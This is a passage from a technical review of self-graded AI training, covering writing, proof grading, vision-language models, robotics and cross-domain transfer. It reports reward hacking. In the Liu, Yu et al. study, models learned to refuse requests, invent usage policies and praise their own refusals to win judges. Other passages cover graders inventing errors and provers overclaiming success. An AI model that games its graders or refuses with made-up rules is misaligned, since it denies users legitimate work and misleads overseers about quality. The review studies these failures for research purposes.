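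With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the version with absolute scores and a fixed rubric. The first kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the second levelled off within a few hundred. They differed in both the kind of score and the order of the criteria, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. On another writing benchmark, which scores each piece separately, they did almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training.

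Human readers preferred the trained model to the original in 70.5% of comparisons. Their preference is better evidence than GPT-5.2's, because people are less likely to share a language model's tastes. Together with the small blind check by Yuan and colleagues, this result suggests that people can see at least some of the gains from self-graded writing practice. But the win rate only measures improvement over the original model, and a 4-billion-parameter model can improve a lot and still not write good fiction.

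### Teaching a model to grade proofs

A mathematical proof has to meet stricter standards than a story, but no program can check a proof written in ordinary language the way Lean checks a formal one. Checking the final answer isn't enough, because faulty reasoning can still reach a correct answer and many theorems have no numerical answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws. DeepSeek's researchers therefore trained a model to grade proofs, then used it to train a model to write them.

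They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader in training had to list any problems it found and give its own score. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the grader's, then:

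score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a grader can earn full marks by correctly giving a flawed proof a score of 0 while describing errors that aren't there. To prevent this, the mathematicians also scored the grader's written analyses, and the researchers used those scores to train a second checker, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The grader's reward became the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark, if the analysis had the right format.

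The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured this quality, so some of the rise may only reflect the grader learning what the meta-verifier rewards.

When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the prover tended to claim success even when the trained grader easily found flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded it for honest assessment as well as for good proofs:

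reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The trained grader supplies the proof score. The assessment score is high when the prover's score for its own proof matches the grader's and the meta-verifier accepts its analysis. If the format is right and the meta-verifier gives full marks, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
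| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, the model earns more reward by admitting it than by claiming success. If a proof can only be completely right or fatally wrong, the model does best by claiming success only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. A correct proof still earns far more than admitting failure, so the model has a reason to fix the problems it finds.

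### Where human labels entered

As the prover improved, it made subtler mistakes, and the grader needed newly labelled proofs to learn from. At first, mathematicians labelled these with the help of several model-written analyses. The researchers later automated the labelling. The grader analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each reported problem is real. If the vote confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no real problem is found, it receives a 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to a mathematician.

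Grading a proof several times helps when the grader notices a flaw only occasionally. If it catches the flaw in one analysis out of five, at least one of eight independent analyses will catch it 83% of the time. But if a shared blind spot keeps the grader from ever catching the flaw, more analyses won't help, and the proof will enter the training data as correct.

This procedure replaced human labelling completely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Those rounds came close to a closed loop, since models from the same line of training wrote the proofs, graded them and checked the grades. But the system as a whole did not bootstrap its ability to grade, because mathematicians had taught the grader and the meta-verifier what a valid criticism looks like. The published results are for the final model, so they don't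 show how much the two automated rounds added.

The final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large search that graded each candidate proof 64 times. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, when the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so these scores don't depend on the model's own grades.

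The model also improved its proofs by repeatedly assessing and revising them. *Reward Engine* warns that researchers can credit a model's critique for gains that came from asking it to try again. But when the prover used its own scores to choose the best of 32 revised proofs, the chosen proofs were clearly better than average, which extra attempts alone can't explain. The trained grader measured this improvement, but it shares much of the prover's training, so the mathematicians' marks are stronger evidence.

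### Whether a grader's skill carries over

Moonshot designed Kimi K2 on the assumption that correcting a grader on checkable tasks also makes it better at judging uncheckable ones. The DeepSeek result gives some reason to doubt this, since practice on checkable answers didn't even teach models to recognise bad proofs. But those models had practised solving problems, whereas Moonshot trained its grader directly on the outside checks. To test the assumption properly, researchers would train a grader only on checkable tasks, then compare its verdicts on stories or essays with those of human readers judging blind.

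*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test, although its graders learned from a stronger model's preferences. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the true standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these graders scored responses immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used both kinds to train other models on general requests.

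Graders that scored immediately and graders that reasoned first agreed with the standard about equally well on a fixed set of answers. But when models trained with the graders that scored immediately, their rewards kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with the reasoning graders scored highly with both their graders and gpt-oss-120b. A grader's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when a model trains against it, because training will lead the model to produce answers that the test didn't include.

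The high scores were misleading too. The models trained with reasoning graders had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judge in the popular benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, rated these responses highly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons and ranked above several leading models of the time. Training with graders that compared answers in pairs produced similarly inflated results.

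Kimi K2's rule against explaining why a response is good would penalise the last part of that trick, but a rubric can forbid only what its writers have thought of. Kimi K2 won 85% of its creative-writing comparisons on the same benchmark. The Llama result makes the blind human votes much better evidence of the quality of Kimi K2's writing than the benchmark score, though it doesn't imply that Kimi K2 cheated.

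## New modalities: images, sound and physical action

When a model learns a new skill in a medium it already handles, such as text, it can reliably read the work it is grading. It may reason badly about a story, a proof or a new kind of logic puzzle, but it rarely mistakes one word for another. In a new modality, such as images, sound or robot movement, errors of perception can affect both the attempt and the grade. To count the mugs on a table, a model has to pick them out in a photograph, and to check the count it has to pick them out again. If it mistakes a jug for a mug the first time, it will probably do so the second time.

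### Errors that the solver and the grader share

Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text. Suppose one of them answers half of a set of questions about pictures correctly and then grades its answers. It approves 90% of the correct ones. When a wrong answer comes from faulty reasoning, the model usually finds the mistake and approves only 30% of such answers. When a wrong answer comes from misreading the picture, the model misreads the picture again and approves 90% of them. The benefit of filtering then depends on what causes the errors:

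| Errors caused by misperception | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy after filtering | Misperceptions among the approved errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 75% | None |
| One fifth | 42% | 68% | 43% |
| Four fifths | 78% | 54% | 92% |

The model's starting accuracy (50%) and its ability to find faulty reasoning are the same in every row. The last column also shows that filtering removes most of the reasoning errors but leaves the misperceptions, so training on the approved answers teaches the model to repeat those misperceptions.

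Majority voting has the same weakness, because every sample depends on the same model's view of the same picture. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check the answers to 500 questions a model wrote about images. The majority vote was wrong on 24% of the questions it kept, and a model judge was wrong on 18%.

Votes can also become less accurate as practice continues. Heakl and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy from 72% to 61% over three rounds for VisPlay, which trains one copy of a model to ask image-based questions that split another copy's vote. In R-Zero, which works on text, vote accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. The decline is therefore not specific to images, though images may lower the starting accuracy.

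A model can misperceive an image and still answer a question about it correctly. In *Do You See Me* (2025), researchers read Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning about images and found visual errors in 29.0% of the responses that reached the right answer. A practice loop that rewards only final answers would reinforce those errors too.

### Whether a model looks at the picture when it checks

One way to test whether a grader uses an image is to remove the image. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with five vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote four or eight answers to each problem from GeoQA, a set of geometry questions, and MathVista, a broader set of visual mathematics problems. It then chose the best of its answers, once with the image and once without. The researchers compared these choices with a majority vote.

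Across the 20 combinations of model, test and number of answers, the chosen answer was right an average of 50.1% of the time with the image and 50.2% without it. Removing the image helped in ten combinations, hurt in nine and made no difference in one. These graders therefore seem to have gained little from the image on average, though Wu and colleagues emphasise the cases where models did better without it. Without the image, graders could still read what the answers said about it, which may have been enough to choose between some answers.

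The majority vote was right 57.7% of the time on average and beat the model's own choice in 19 of the 20 combinations. Part of that difference comes from graders that did not follow their instructions. On the geometry questions, one 3-billion-parameter model tended to solve the problem again instead of picking an answer. Its accuracy was 44.2% when it answered once and 27.5% when it chose among four of its answers.

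Wu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models lack text models' ability to verify. But their experiment had no text-only comparison, and Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models gain almost nothing from grading their own text either. Reinforcement learning may therefore explain part of the result. *When to Rethink* (2026) reports that self-checking in vision-language models depends on the grader's ability and the wording of its instructions, as it does in text.

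Some methods try to grade perception separately. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) has a model describe the image, then tests whether a strong text-only model can solve the problem from that description. If it can't, the description probably left out or misreported something important. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains only on samples whose description of the image has passed a check.

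### Training a model to judge answers about images

A model can practise judging by planting errors for itself to find. Lin, Hu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model this way in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025). The model described an image, then rewrote a description with deliberate mistakes, such as a changed number or colour. The researchers treated the unaltered version as the better one. For questions with short answers, they paired the model's most common answer with one of its other answers.

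The model then judged each pair in both orders and explained its choice. The researchers kept the explanations only when the model had picked the supposedly better answer both times, and fine-tuned it on them. They repeated the process with the improved judge, for four rounds in all. The share of judgements that passed this filter rose from 19% to 43%.

On VL-RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers about an image, the score rose from 38.3% to 53.8% (51% in the paper's abstract), level with a Llama model of 90 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 50%, so practice mostly brought the model from well below chance to about chance. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 49.9% to 53.9%, with the largest gain on questions about images (56.5% to 68.9%) and almost none on safety. On one set of captions with unusually varied pictures, the model's score for judging correctness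 fell from 58% to 52%.

Planted errors are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. If the model mistakes a jug for a mug, its unaltered description contains that error, but the training pair still presents the description as the good example. As a judge, the model learns to detect the errors it planted, which may not resemble those it makes unintentionally.

### A guessing game with a known answer

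A game can supply grades that don't depend on anyone's judgement of the picture. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game "Who Is the Spy?". One model plays four civilians, who all receive the same image, and a spy, who receives a blank one. The players take turns giving clues about the image, and the spy has to bluff by building on what the others have said. After two rounds of clues, the civilians vote on who the spy is.

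The game's software records which player had the blank image, so it can grade the votes. A civilian earns 1 for naming the spy, −0.5 for answering that it is unsure and −1 for naming another civilian. With four other players to choose from, a blind guess earns −0.5 on average, the same as answering that it is unsure. Naming a player therefore earns more on average only if the clues help the civilian guess better than chance.

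The grades for the clues come from the votes:

spy's reward = −0.1 × (votes for the spy − average votes per civilian)

civilian's reward = 0.025 × (votes for the spy − average votes per civilian) − 0.1 × (votes for this civilian − average votes per civilian)

Suppose two players vote for the spy and two vote for a civilian whose clue didn't fit the picture. The spy earns −0.15, that civilian about −0.11 and each of the other three about 0.09. The rewards add up to zero, and the civilian is penalised for the misleading clue. But the civilians are all the same model, so the check on the clues is only as good as that model's perception, even though the check on the votes comes from outside. If they all mistake the jug for a mug, a clue about "two mugs" arouses no suspicion.

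The researchers alternated between training the model's clues and training its votes. When they trained only the clues, whose grades depend on the model's votes, progress levelled off early. Alternating raised final accuracy on a visual logic test about two points above training clues alone and one point above training votes alone.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 41.1% on six tests of visual mathematics and reasoning before practice and between 44.3% and 44.5% afterwards, depending on whether the game used computer-generated scenes, charts or photographs. Two InternVL3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, gained 1.8 and 1.6 points. The players solved no mathematics problems during the game, so the gains on those tests came from practising something else.

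### Computing answers from a description

Many successors have a model write and answer questions about images, as R-Zero did with text. *V-Zero* (2026) grades the answers by majority vote, and *RISE* (2026) adds a supervisor that checks the questions and the labels. In *DUEL* (2026), a challenger writes nearly identical claims about an image and a solver judges whether each is true.

Heakl and colleagues calculate answers instead of taking a vote. Their model first turns an image into a structured description, such as a list of objects and their positions or a table of the values in a chart. Hand-written programs then use the description to generate a question and compute its answer. If a chart shows 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States, a program can ask for the difference and calculate 994. The model also checks each fact behind the answer separately against the image, and the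 system discards the question if any fact fails.

People judged 94.4% of the resulting answers correct, compared with 76.4% for majority voting. To see whether this helped, the researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL with their method and with earlier ones. EvoLMM rewards a solver for agreeing with most of its own samples, and VISE rewards a model for locating the same object after a known change to the image. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on ten benchmarks.

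| Method | Source of the grade | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before practice | – | 59.2% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| VisPlay | Majority vote | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| EvoLMM | Agreement among samples | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Vision-Zero | Identity of the spy, and votes | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| VISE | Consistency after a known change | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
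| Heakl and colleagues | Programs reading a checked description | +3.2 | +2.3 | +2.4 |

Agreement barely helped these models. Vision-Zero also helped them less than it helped the older Qwen2.5 model, though Heakl and colleagues used different benchmarks and were running a method that competed with their own.

More accurate grades explain only part of the lead held by the researchers' own method. Without the fact-check, the 2-billion-parameter model still finished at 60.9%, ahead of every rival. The hand-written programs also supplied human knowledge of which questions are worth asking, and the gain rose from 1.9 points with 10 kinds of question to 3.2 with 70. The accuracy of the descriptions also mattered. When the researchers used the model's descriptions without first training it to write better ones, 13% of the computed answers were wrong, and practice lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 58.0%.

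Practice also improved the model's reasoning about images more than its perception of them. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points on questions about the difference between two values in a chart, but hardly changed on questions about whether an object was present. One reason may be that the researchers kept the image-processing component fixed. However, the model learned to describe images more accurately by training on the descriptions that did best in its own checks. Its scores against human annotations rose by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams.

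Since the same model writes the descriptions and checks them, Heakl and colleagues tested whether it misses its own mistakes. They altered 247 facts, and the model rejected 244 of them. They then had four other models examine the facts it had written and approved. At least two of the four rejected 26.7% of the arrows it had reported in diagrams, 8.3% of the chart values and none of the objects. Those models can be wrong too, so these are not exact error rates. But they suggest that a model can catch almost every planted error and still miss many of its own, and that it misses far more in some kinds of visual detail than in others.

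*Tempo-Zero* (2026) avoids the problem by using programs to generate both the videos and the questions, so the right answer is known before any model processes the video. However, the model practises on synthetic video, which may lack the features that make real footage hard to interpret.

### Grading generated images and sound

Some models can both interpret and generate images. According to *SRUM* (2025), such a model may correctly judge whether a picture matches its prompt but still fail to draw one that does. Because of this generation-verification gap, the model can practise by drawing pictures, grading them itself and training on the grades.

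For the prompt "a red cup to the left of two blue plates", the model would draw several pictures and then grade them. *SRUM* gives one reward for the overall layout and another for individual objects, so a picture with the right arrangement but three plates can earn partial credit. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) measures how well each word of the prompt fits the picture, which can show that "left" is wrong while "red cup" is right.

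*SUDER* (2025) treats drawing and describing as reverse tasks and uses each to reward the other. A picture gets a high reward if the model would be likely to write the original prompt when given that picture.

Grading a picture against a prompt is easier in one respect than answering a question about a photograph, because the prompt specifies what the picture should contain. But the grader still can't teach a distinction it can't detect, so a model that confuses left and right in pictures will reward the wrong layouts. The drawing side might also find ways to raise its grade without improving the picture, such as writing the words of the prompt inside it. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) has the model's two sides give each other difficult inputs, but uses fixed scoring functions to grade the results instead of relying on the model's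 own grades.

The same approach could work for sound. A model that reads a sentence aloud can transcribe its own recording and compare the transcript with the original. It should transcribe without access to the original, because otherwise it may get a mumbled "fifteen" right only because the word is in the text. Even a perfect transcript shows only that the words are intelligible. Whether the voice sounds natural is a matter of taste, which is as hard for a model to grade in its own speech as in its own prose. When a model practises transcribing other people's speech, voting has the same weakness as it does with images. If the model usually transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" for speakers with a certain accent, the majority vote will reward "fifty".

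### Robots that estimate how much is left to do

Robots have an advantage over models that answer questions about a fixed picture, because a robot's actions change what its cameras show. A grader can use the camera images to check whether a block is in the right corner, even if it couldn't work out how to push the block there.

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used this difference to let robots practise with rewards from their own model. They started with PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data, and trained it on recordings of people operating robot arms. The model learned to use the camera image and the instruction to predict what the person did next and how many time steps remained in the task.

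During practice, a frozen copy of the trained model supplied the grades. If d(o, g) is its estimate of the steps left to reach goal g when the camera shows o, the reward for one action is:

reward = d(image before the action, g) − d(image after the action, g)

An action that cuts the estimate from 12 steps to 10 earns a reward of 2. If the robot drops the object and the estimate jumps from 10 to 30, the action earns −20. Each action also gets credit for later rewards, which shrink by a tenth per step. If an action earns 2 and the next two earn 1 and 6, the first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 6, or 7.76. The attempt counts as a success when the estimate falls to nearly zero.

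| Task | Amount of practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing real blocks together | About 20 hours on 3 or 4 robots | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Pushing simulated blocks, after recordings of real ones | 3% more attempts | 22% | 59% |
| Pushing a real banana | About 8 hours on 2 robots | 63% | 85% |

Practice was far more efficient than collecting more recordings. A robot that trained on 20% of the recordings and then practised for the equivalent of another 3% did much better than one that trained on 80% and never practised.

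The banana result bears on whether practice can add ability, because none of the recordings contained a banana, although the model had already practised with blocks. Because a banana is long, an inaccurate push makes it spin instead of moving it forward. During practice the robot learned to push from the middle or the tips. The model graded itself, but it was grading real pushes, which provided information about bananas that the recordings lacked. The argument that a closed loop gains no new information therefore doesn't apply.

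The grader's ability to interpret events was crucial to the gains from practice. To test this, the researchers kept PaLI in control of the robot and replaced only the grader. Practice helped much less when the grader's vision and language components had been trained separately. When the grader had no earlier training, practice on small sets of recordings barely helped at all. Results were better with a PaLI grader and 20% of the recordings than with the separately trained grader and 80%.

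The grader also has to be able to observe the outcome. In a simulated task where a robot inserts a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had gone all the way in, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a reward from the simulator for actual success. This made the grading in that task partly external. They also found that success rates can fall if practice continues after they peak. As in text, a policy that trains for long enough may learn to score well on the estimate instead of achieving the goal.

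### Resets, cost and safety

A language model can attempt the same puzzle a thousand times from the same text, but a robot's surroundings have to be reset before it can repeat an attempt from the same starting point. In the block experiments, one person supervised all the robots and reset a table if a block fell off it or if five minutes had passed since its blocks were last shuffled. Pushing tasks need relatively few such resets because the end of one attempt can serve as the start of the next, whereas a robot practising how to crack eggs would need a new egg each time.

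Some skills are also hard to practise because the robot has to carry out others first. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024), an earlier method for robots that combine separate skills, includes a task in which a robot sweeps toys into a bin. The robot may have to carry out up to 19 other skills before it can practise the sweep. Because practice can take this much work, it matters which skill the robot practises. The method estimates how competent the robot is at each skill, how much practice would improve it, and how much that improvement would help with the robot's tasks. A skill that often fails may be a poor choice if practice won't improve it or few tasks need it. After a few hours of practice, the robot did better at two long real-world tasks.

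The block experiments took about 60 to 80 robot-hours each. Adding computers can speed up practice on text almost without limit, but real robots work at a fixed pace and each one costs money. Simulation avoids this cost, though what a robot learns in simulation may not transfer to real objects.

A failed attempt by a robot can also break things or injure someone, whereas a wrong answer to a puzzle does no harm. Even with small blocks on a table, which are about as safe as physical practice gets, the operator could stop an attempt if the robot got into a bad position. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that the grader has little basis for judging how bad a serious failure is, or how to recover from one, because people's recordings contain few of them.

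### Which thresholds are higher

A grader has to meet a higher standard when a task involves perception. A vision-language model's grades can be better than chance on average but still mislead on details such as diagram arrows or small differences in position, where the model repeats the same mistakes. Developers would need to measure its reliability separately for each kind of visual detail, using human annotations or a stronger model.

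It is less clear that the solver needs more skill. The simulated block-pusher more than doubled its success rate from 22%, so a weak starting policy did not prevent improvement when the grader could recognise progress. But both the policy and the grader had already learned from people's recordings, and the full set for the simulated blocks contained 181,020. A robot seems to need far more human help before it can practise alone than a language model does with a new kind of puzzle, because its original training included a great deal of text but no robot movement.

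A physical goal can still be easier to grade than prose. A camera can show whether a banana has reached the left side of a table, whereas the quality of a story is a matter of judgement. This advantage disappears when the outcome is hidden, as with the peg, or when the goal also requires judgement, such as tidying a room nicely.

The sizes of the gains don't show how much harder a new modality is. Gemma improved by 10 points on logic puzzles, the vision-language models by 2 or 3 and the robots by more than 20. But the Gemma and robot figures come from tests close to what the models had practised, and the image figures from broad benchmarks. A fairer comparison would give one model the same puzzles as text and as pictures, and measure how often it approves its own right and wrong answers in each form. The experiments by Wu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and Heakl and colleagues used only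 images, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from perception and how much from the questions.

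## Whether gains in one domain carry over to others

In Vision-Zero, models became slightly better at visual mathematics by playing a guessing game that contained no mathematics. Researchers call this transfer, a change in performance in one domain caused by practice in another. If practice on number puzzles also improves a model's science or programming, developers can build general skill from a few tasks that are easy to check. Otherwise, they need separate exercises and reliable grades for every skill.

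### What can carry over

Suppose a model practises the 24 puzzle and then scores higher in school algebra. It may have learned a method that suits both, such as working backwards from the target. It may have picked up a habit, such as checking a result before answering. It may only have learned to present its answers in a form that the grading program can read. Or practice may have given it better access to algebra it already knew from pretraining, for example by making it write out its working. Each explanation calls for a different control:

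| What may have carried over | A control that would help to show it |
|---|---|
| Output format | Grade the same answers again, accepting any layout, or train a copy of the model only to use the right layout |
| Access to earlier knowledge | Train a copy with random rewards and see whether it gains as much |
| A habit | Count the habit in the new domain before and after practice, then teach a copy the habit alone |
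| A reasoning method | Compare new problems that need the method with equally hard ones that don't |

Researchers have used some of these controls within a single domain. Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama habits before it practised Countdown, and Shao and colleagues trained models with random rewards. Studies of transfer usually control for format at most, so a higher score in a new domain often has several possible causes.

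### Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics

The most direct evidence from self-set practice comes from Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming exercises and Python supplies the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters this way and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The general base model's average score rose 10.9 points, from 27.5% to 38.4%, and that of a version specialised in code rose 15.2 points, from 23.9% to 39.1%. Six models that had practised on programming problems collected by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

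That comparison exaggerates the advantage of self-set exercises. Four of the six models started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 37.0%, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from the same code model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero still gained more than three times as much, at 15.2 points.

Both Absolute Zero models finished only slightly above the instruction-tuned model's 37.0%. Practice on invented programs therefore brought them to about the same level in mathematics as Qwen's ordinary instruction tuning would have. This is notable because the practice used no human-written mathematics problems, but it doesn't show that the models learned new mathematics.

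The size of the gain depended heavily on the starting model. Among the code models, mathematics scores rose by 7.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 15.2 for the 7-billion and 22.8 for the 14-billion. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 3.4% to 6.8%. Training Llama directly on mathematics problems raised its score to only 7.2%, so the weak transfer seems to be due more to the model than to the choice of exercises.

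The type of exercise mattered too. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 32.0% in mathematics when it practised only predicting program outputs. Adding practice at finding an input for a given output raised this to 33.3%, and then adding practice at writing a program from examples raised it to 38.4%. If the model had learned only a readable answer format, we would expect the type of exercise to matter less.

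Qi and colleagues later tested the released Absolute Zero models alongside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The Absolute Zero models' MATH-500 scores come from the original report.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Absolute Zero, general base model | Absolute Zero, code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 90.2% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 74.4% | 72.6% |
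| Hardest MATH problems | 49.7% | 32.8% | 40.1% |
| Word problems with tables (TabMWP) | 91.9% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Knights and Knaves | 18.1% | 5.1% | 8.5% |

These scores don't refute the original claim, because Absolute Zero began with models that had no instruction tuning, while the comparison model began with one that did. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. To find out whether practice helped on these tests, they would need the two starting models' scores before practice, with the same prompts.

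Format may account for part of the difference. Blind guessing would score about 7.1% on the Knights and Knaves puzzles, so a score of 5.1% suggests the model often gave incomplete or unreadable answers. The re-test still limits what we can claim for Absolute Zero, since its models were not generally better at reasoning than an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. A fairer experiment would run Absolute Zero on the instruction-tuned model and test it before and after.

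### Which domains gain from practice in others

In other studies of transfer, researchers supply the exercises and grade the answers with outside checks, which makes domains easier to compare. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of exercises in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting a program's output or input without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 exercises from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six domains.

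Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after practice in other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after practice in the same domain. The pattern was similar in both models. Practising a mixture of all six domains generally worked as well for each domain as practising that domain alone, although the mixture contained six times as many exercises.

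The researchers trained every model until its accuracy levelled off, so that each had time to learn to follow the instructions. This makes comparisons between practice domains fairer, but each model's gain over the untrained base model still includes whatever it gained from learning the format.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 exercises from each of four domains. The logic exercises were Knights and Knaves problems, and the puzzles came from a collection of 36 other types. The table gives the change in percentage points from the first training step to the last.

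| Practice domain | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practising Knights and Knaves puzzles raised the mathematics score almost as much as practising mathematics did, but practising mathematics improved the Knights and Knaves score only a little. Since every kind of practice raised MATH-500 by 18 points or more, most of that gain probably has a common cause, such as clearer answers or better use of mathematics the model already knew. Random rewards had produced a gain of similar size in a different Qwen model.

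In the science column, the gains from practice in mathematics and logic are weak evidence that scientific reasoning improved. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average, but the model began at 8–11%. It must often have failed to give an answer that the program could read. Practice in mathematics raised its score to 19.6% and practice in logic raised it to 21.5%, both still below chance.

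*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports transfer from more surprising sources. The researchers wrote more than 100 programs that generate exercises and check the answers. The exercises are new each time, so a model can't succeed by remembering answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of exercises and tested it on others. Practice on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, from 23.8% to 45.6%. Practice on algorithmic tasks raised algebra by 29.1 points and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%.

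Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games taught the model to work within constraints, which also helps in algebra. But practice on games barely improved the model at games, and in a separate test on a game it hadn't practised, accuracy rose only from zero to 3.3%. It therefore seems unlikely that the model had mastered a method from games and applied it to algebra. Something more general, such as longer or more orderly working, would explain the result better. The researchers left the reward for correct formatting out of these scores, but better formatting could still have raised them, because a program can't mark an answer as right unless it can read it.

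Practice on algebra or games didn't help every skill, and it lowered scores by about 2 points on ARC, a set of visual patterns written as text. Gains on established tests also varied by model. After practice on generated mathematics, Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while the score of a similarly sized Llama model rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

### How format can look like transfer

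In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which helps separate gains in reasoning from gains in formatting answers. They concluded that training on mathematics improves performance on puzzles but worsens it on programming, though the detailed scores support a more limited conclusion.

Researchers tested this with two kinds of logic puzzle, Knights and Knaves and Zebra puzzles. In Zebra puzzles, the solver uses clues to match people with their houses, pets and so on. The base model's score on Zebra puzzles rose from 0.3% to 21.5% after practice on general mathematics problems, and to 31.2% after practice on code. The instruction-tuned model scored 31.5% before any practice, and its score fell slightly after practice on mathematics. The base model had probably been failing to give usable answers, a problem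 that instruction tuning had already fixed.

Cheng and colleagues tested two other mathematics-trained versions of the same base model on Zebra puzzles they had generated, and both scored 1% or less. The apparent effect of mathematics training on these puzzles therefore depends greatly on the test and its instructions for answering.

The evidence for transfer to Knights and Knaves puzzles is stronger. Practising mathematics raised the base model's score from 17.9% to 26.7% and the instruction-tuned model's from 10.1% to 25.0%. However, the prompt may explain part of the instruction-tuned model's gain. Qi and colleagues measured about 18% for the same model with a different prompt, so the original prompt may have lowered its starting score, and the model may have adapted to that prompt during practice.

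A model can also appear to lose a skill because the format of its answers has changed. When the base model practised on code, its MATH-500 score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, while the instruction-tuned model's rose from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues read the base model's outputs and found that practice on code had made its answers to other questions inconsistent in format. Part of the drop therefore came from the grading program sometimes failing to extract answers, rather than from worse reasoning.

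### When practice in one domain harms another

The largest loss came from practice on Countdown. The base model's Countdown score rose from 1.1% to 76.6%, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. The instruction-tuned model practised the same puzzles and lost only about 2 points in programming. When the base model practised a mixture of Countdown and general mathematics, its programming average was 64.2%, so varied exercises prevented most of the loss.

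Training on general mathematics raised the base model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 70.1% to 82.0%, but lowered its score on MBPP, a similar test, from 64.8% to 39.2%. A general loss of programming skill can't explain the HumanEval gain. The prompts may have affected the results, since those for MBPP included three worked examples and those for HumanEval included none.

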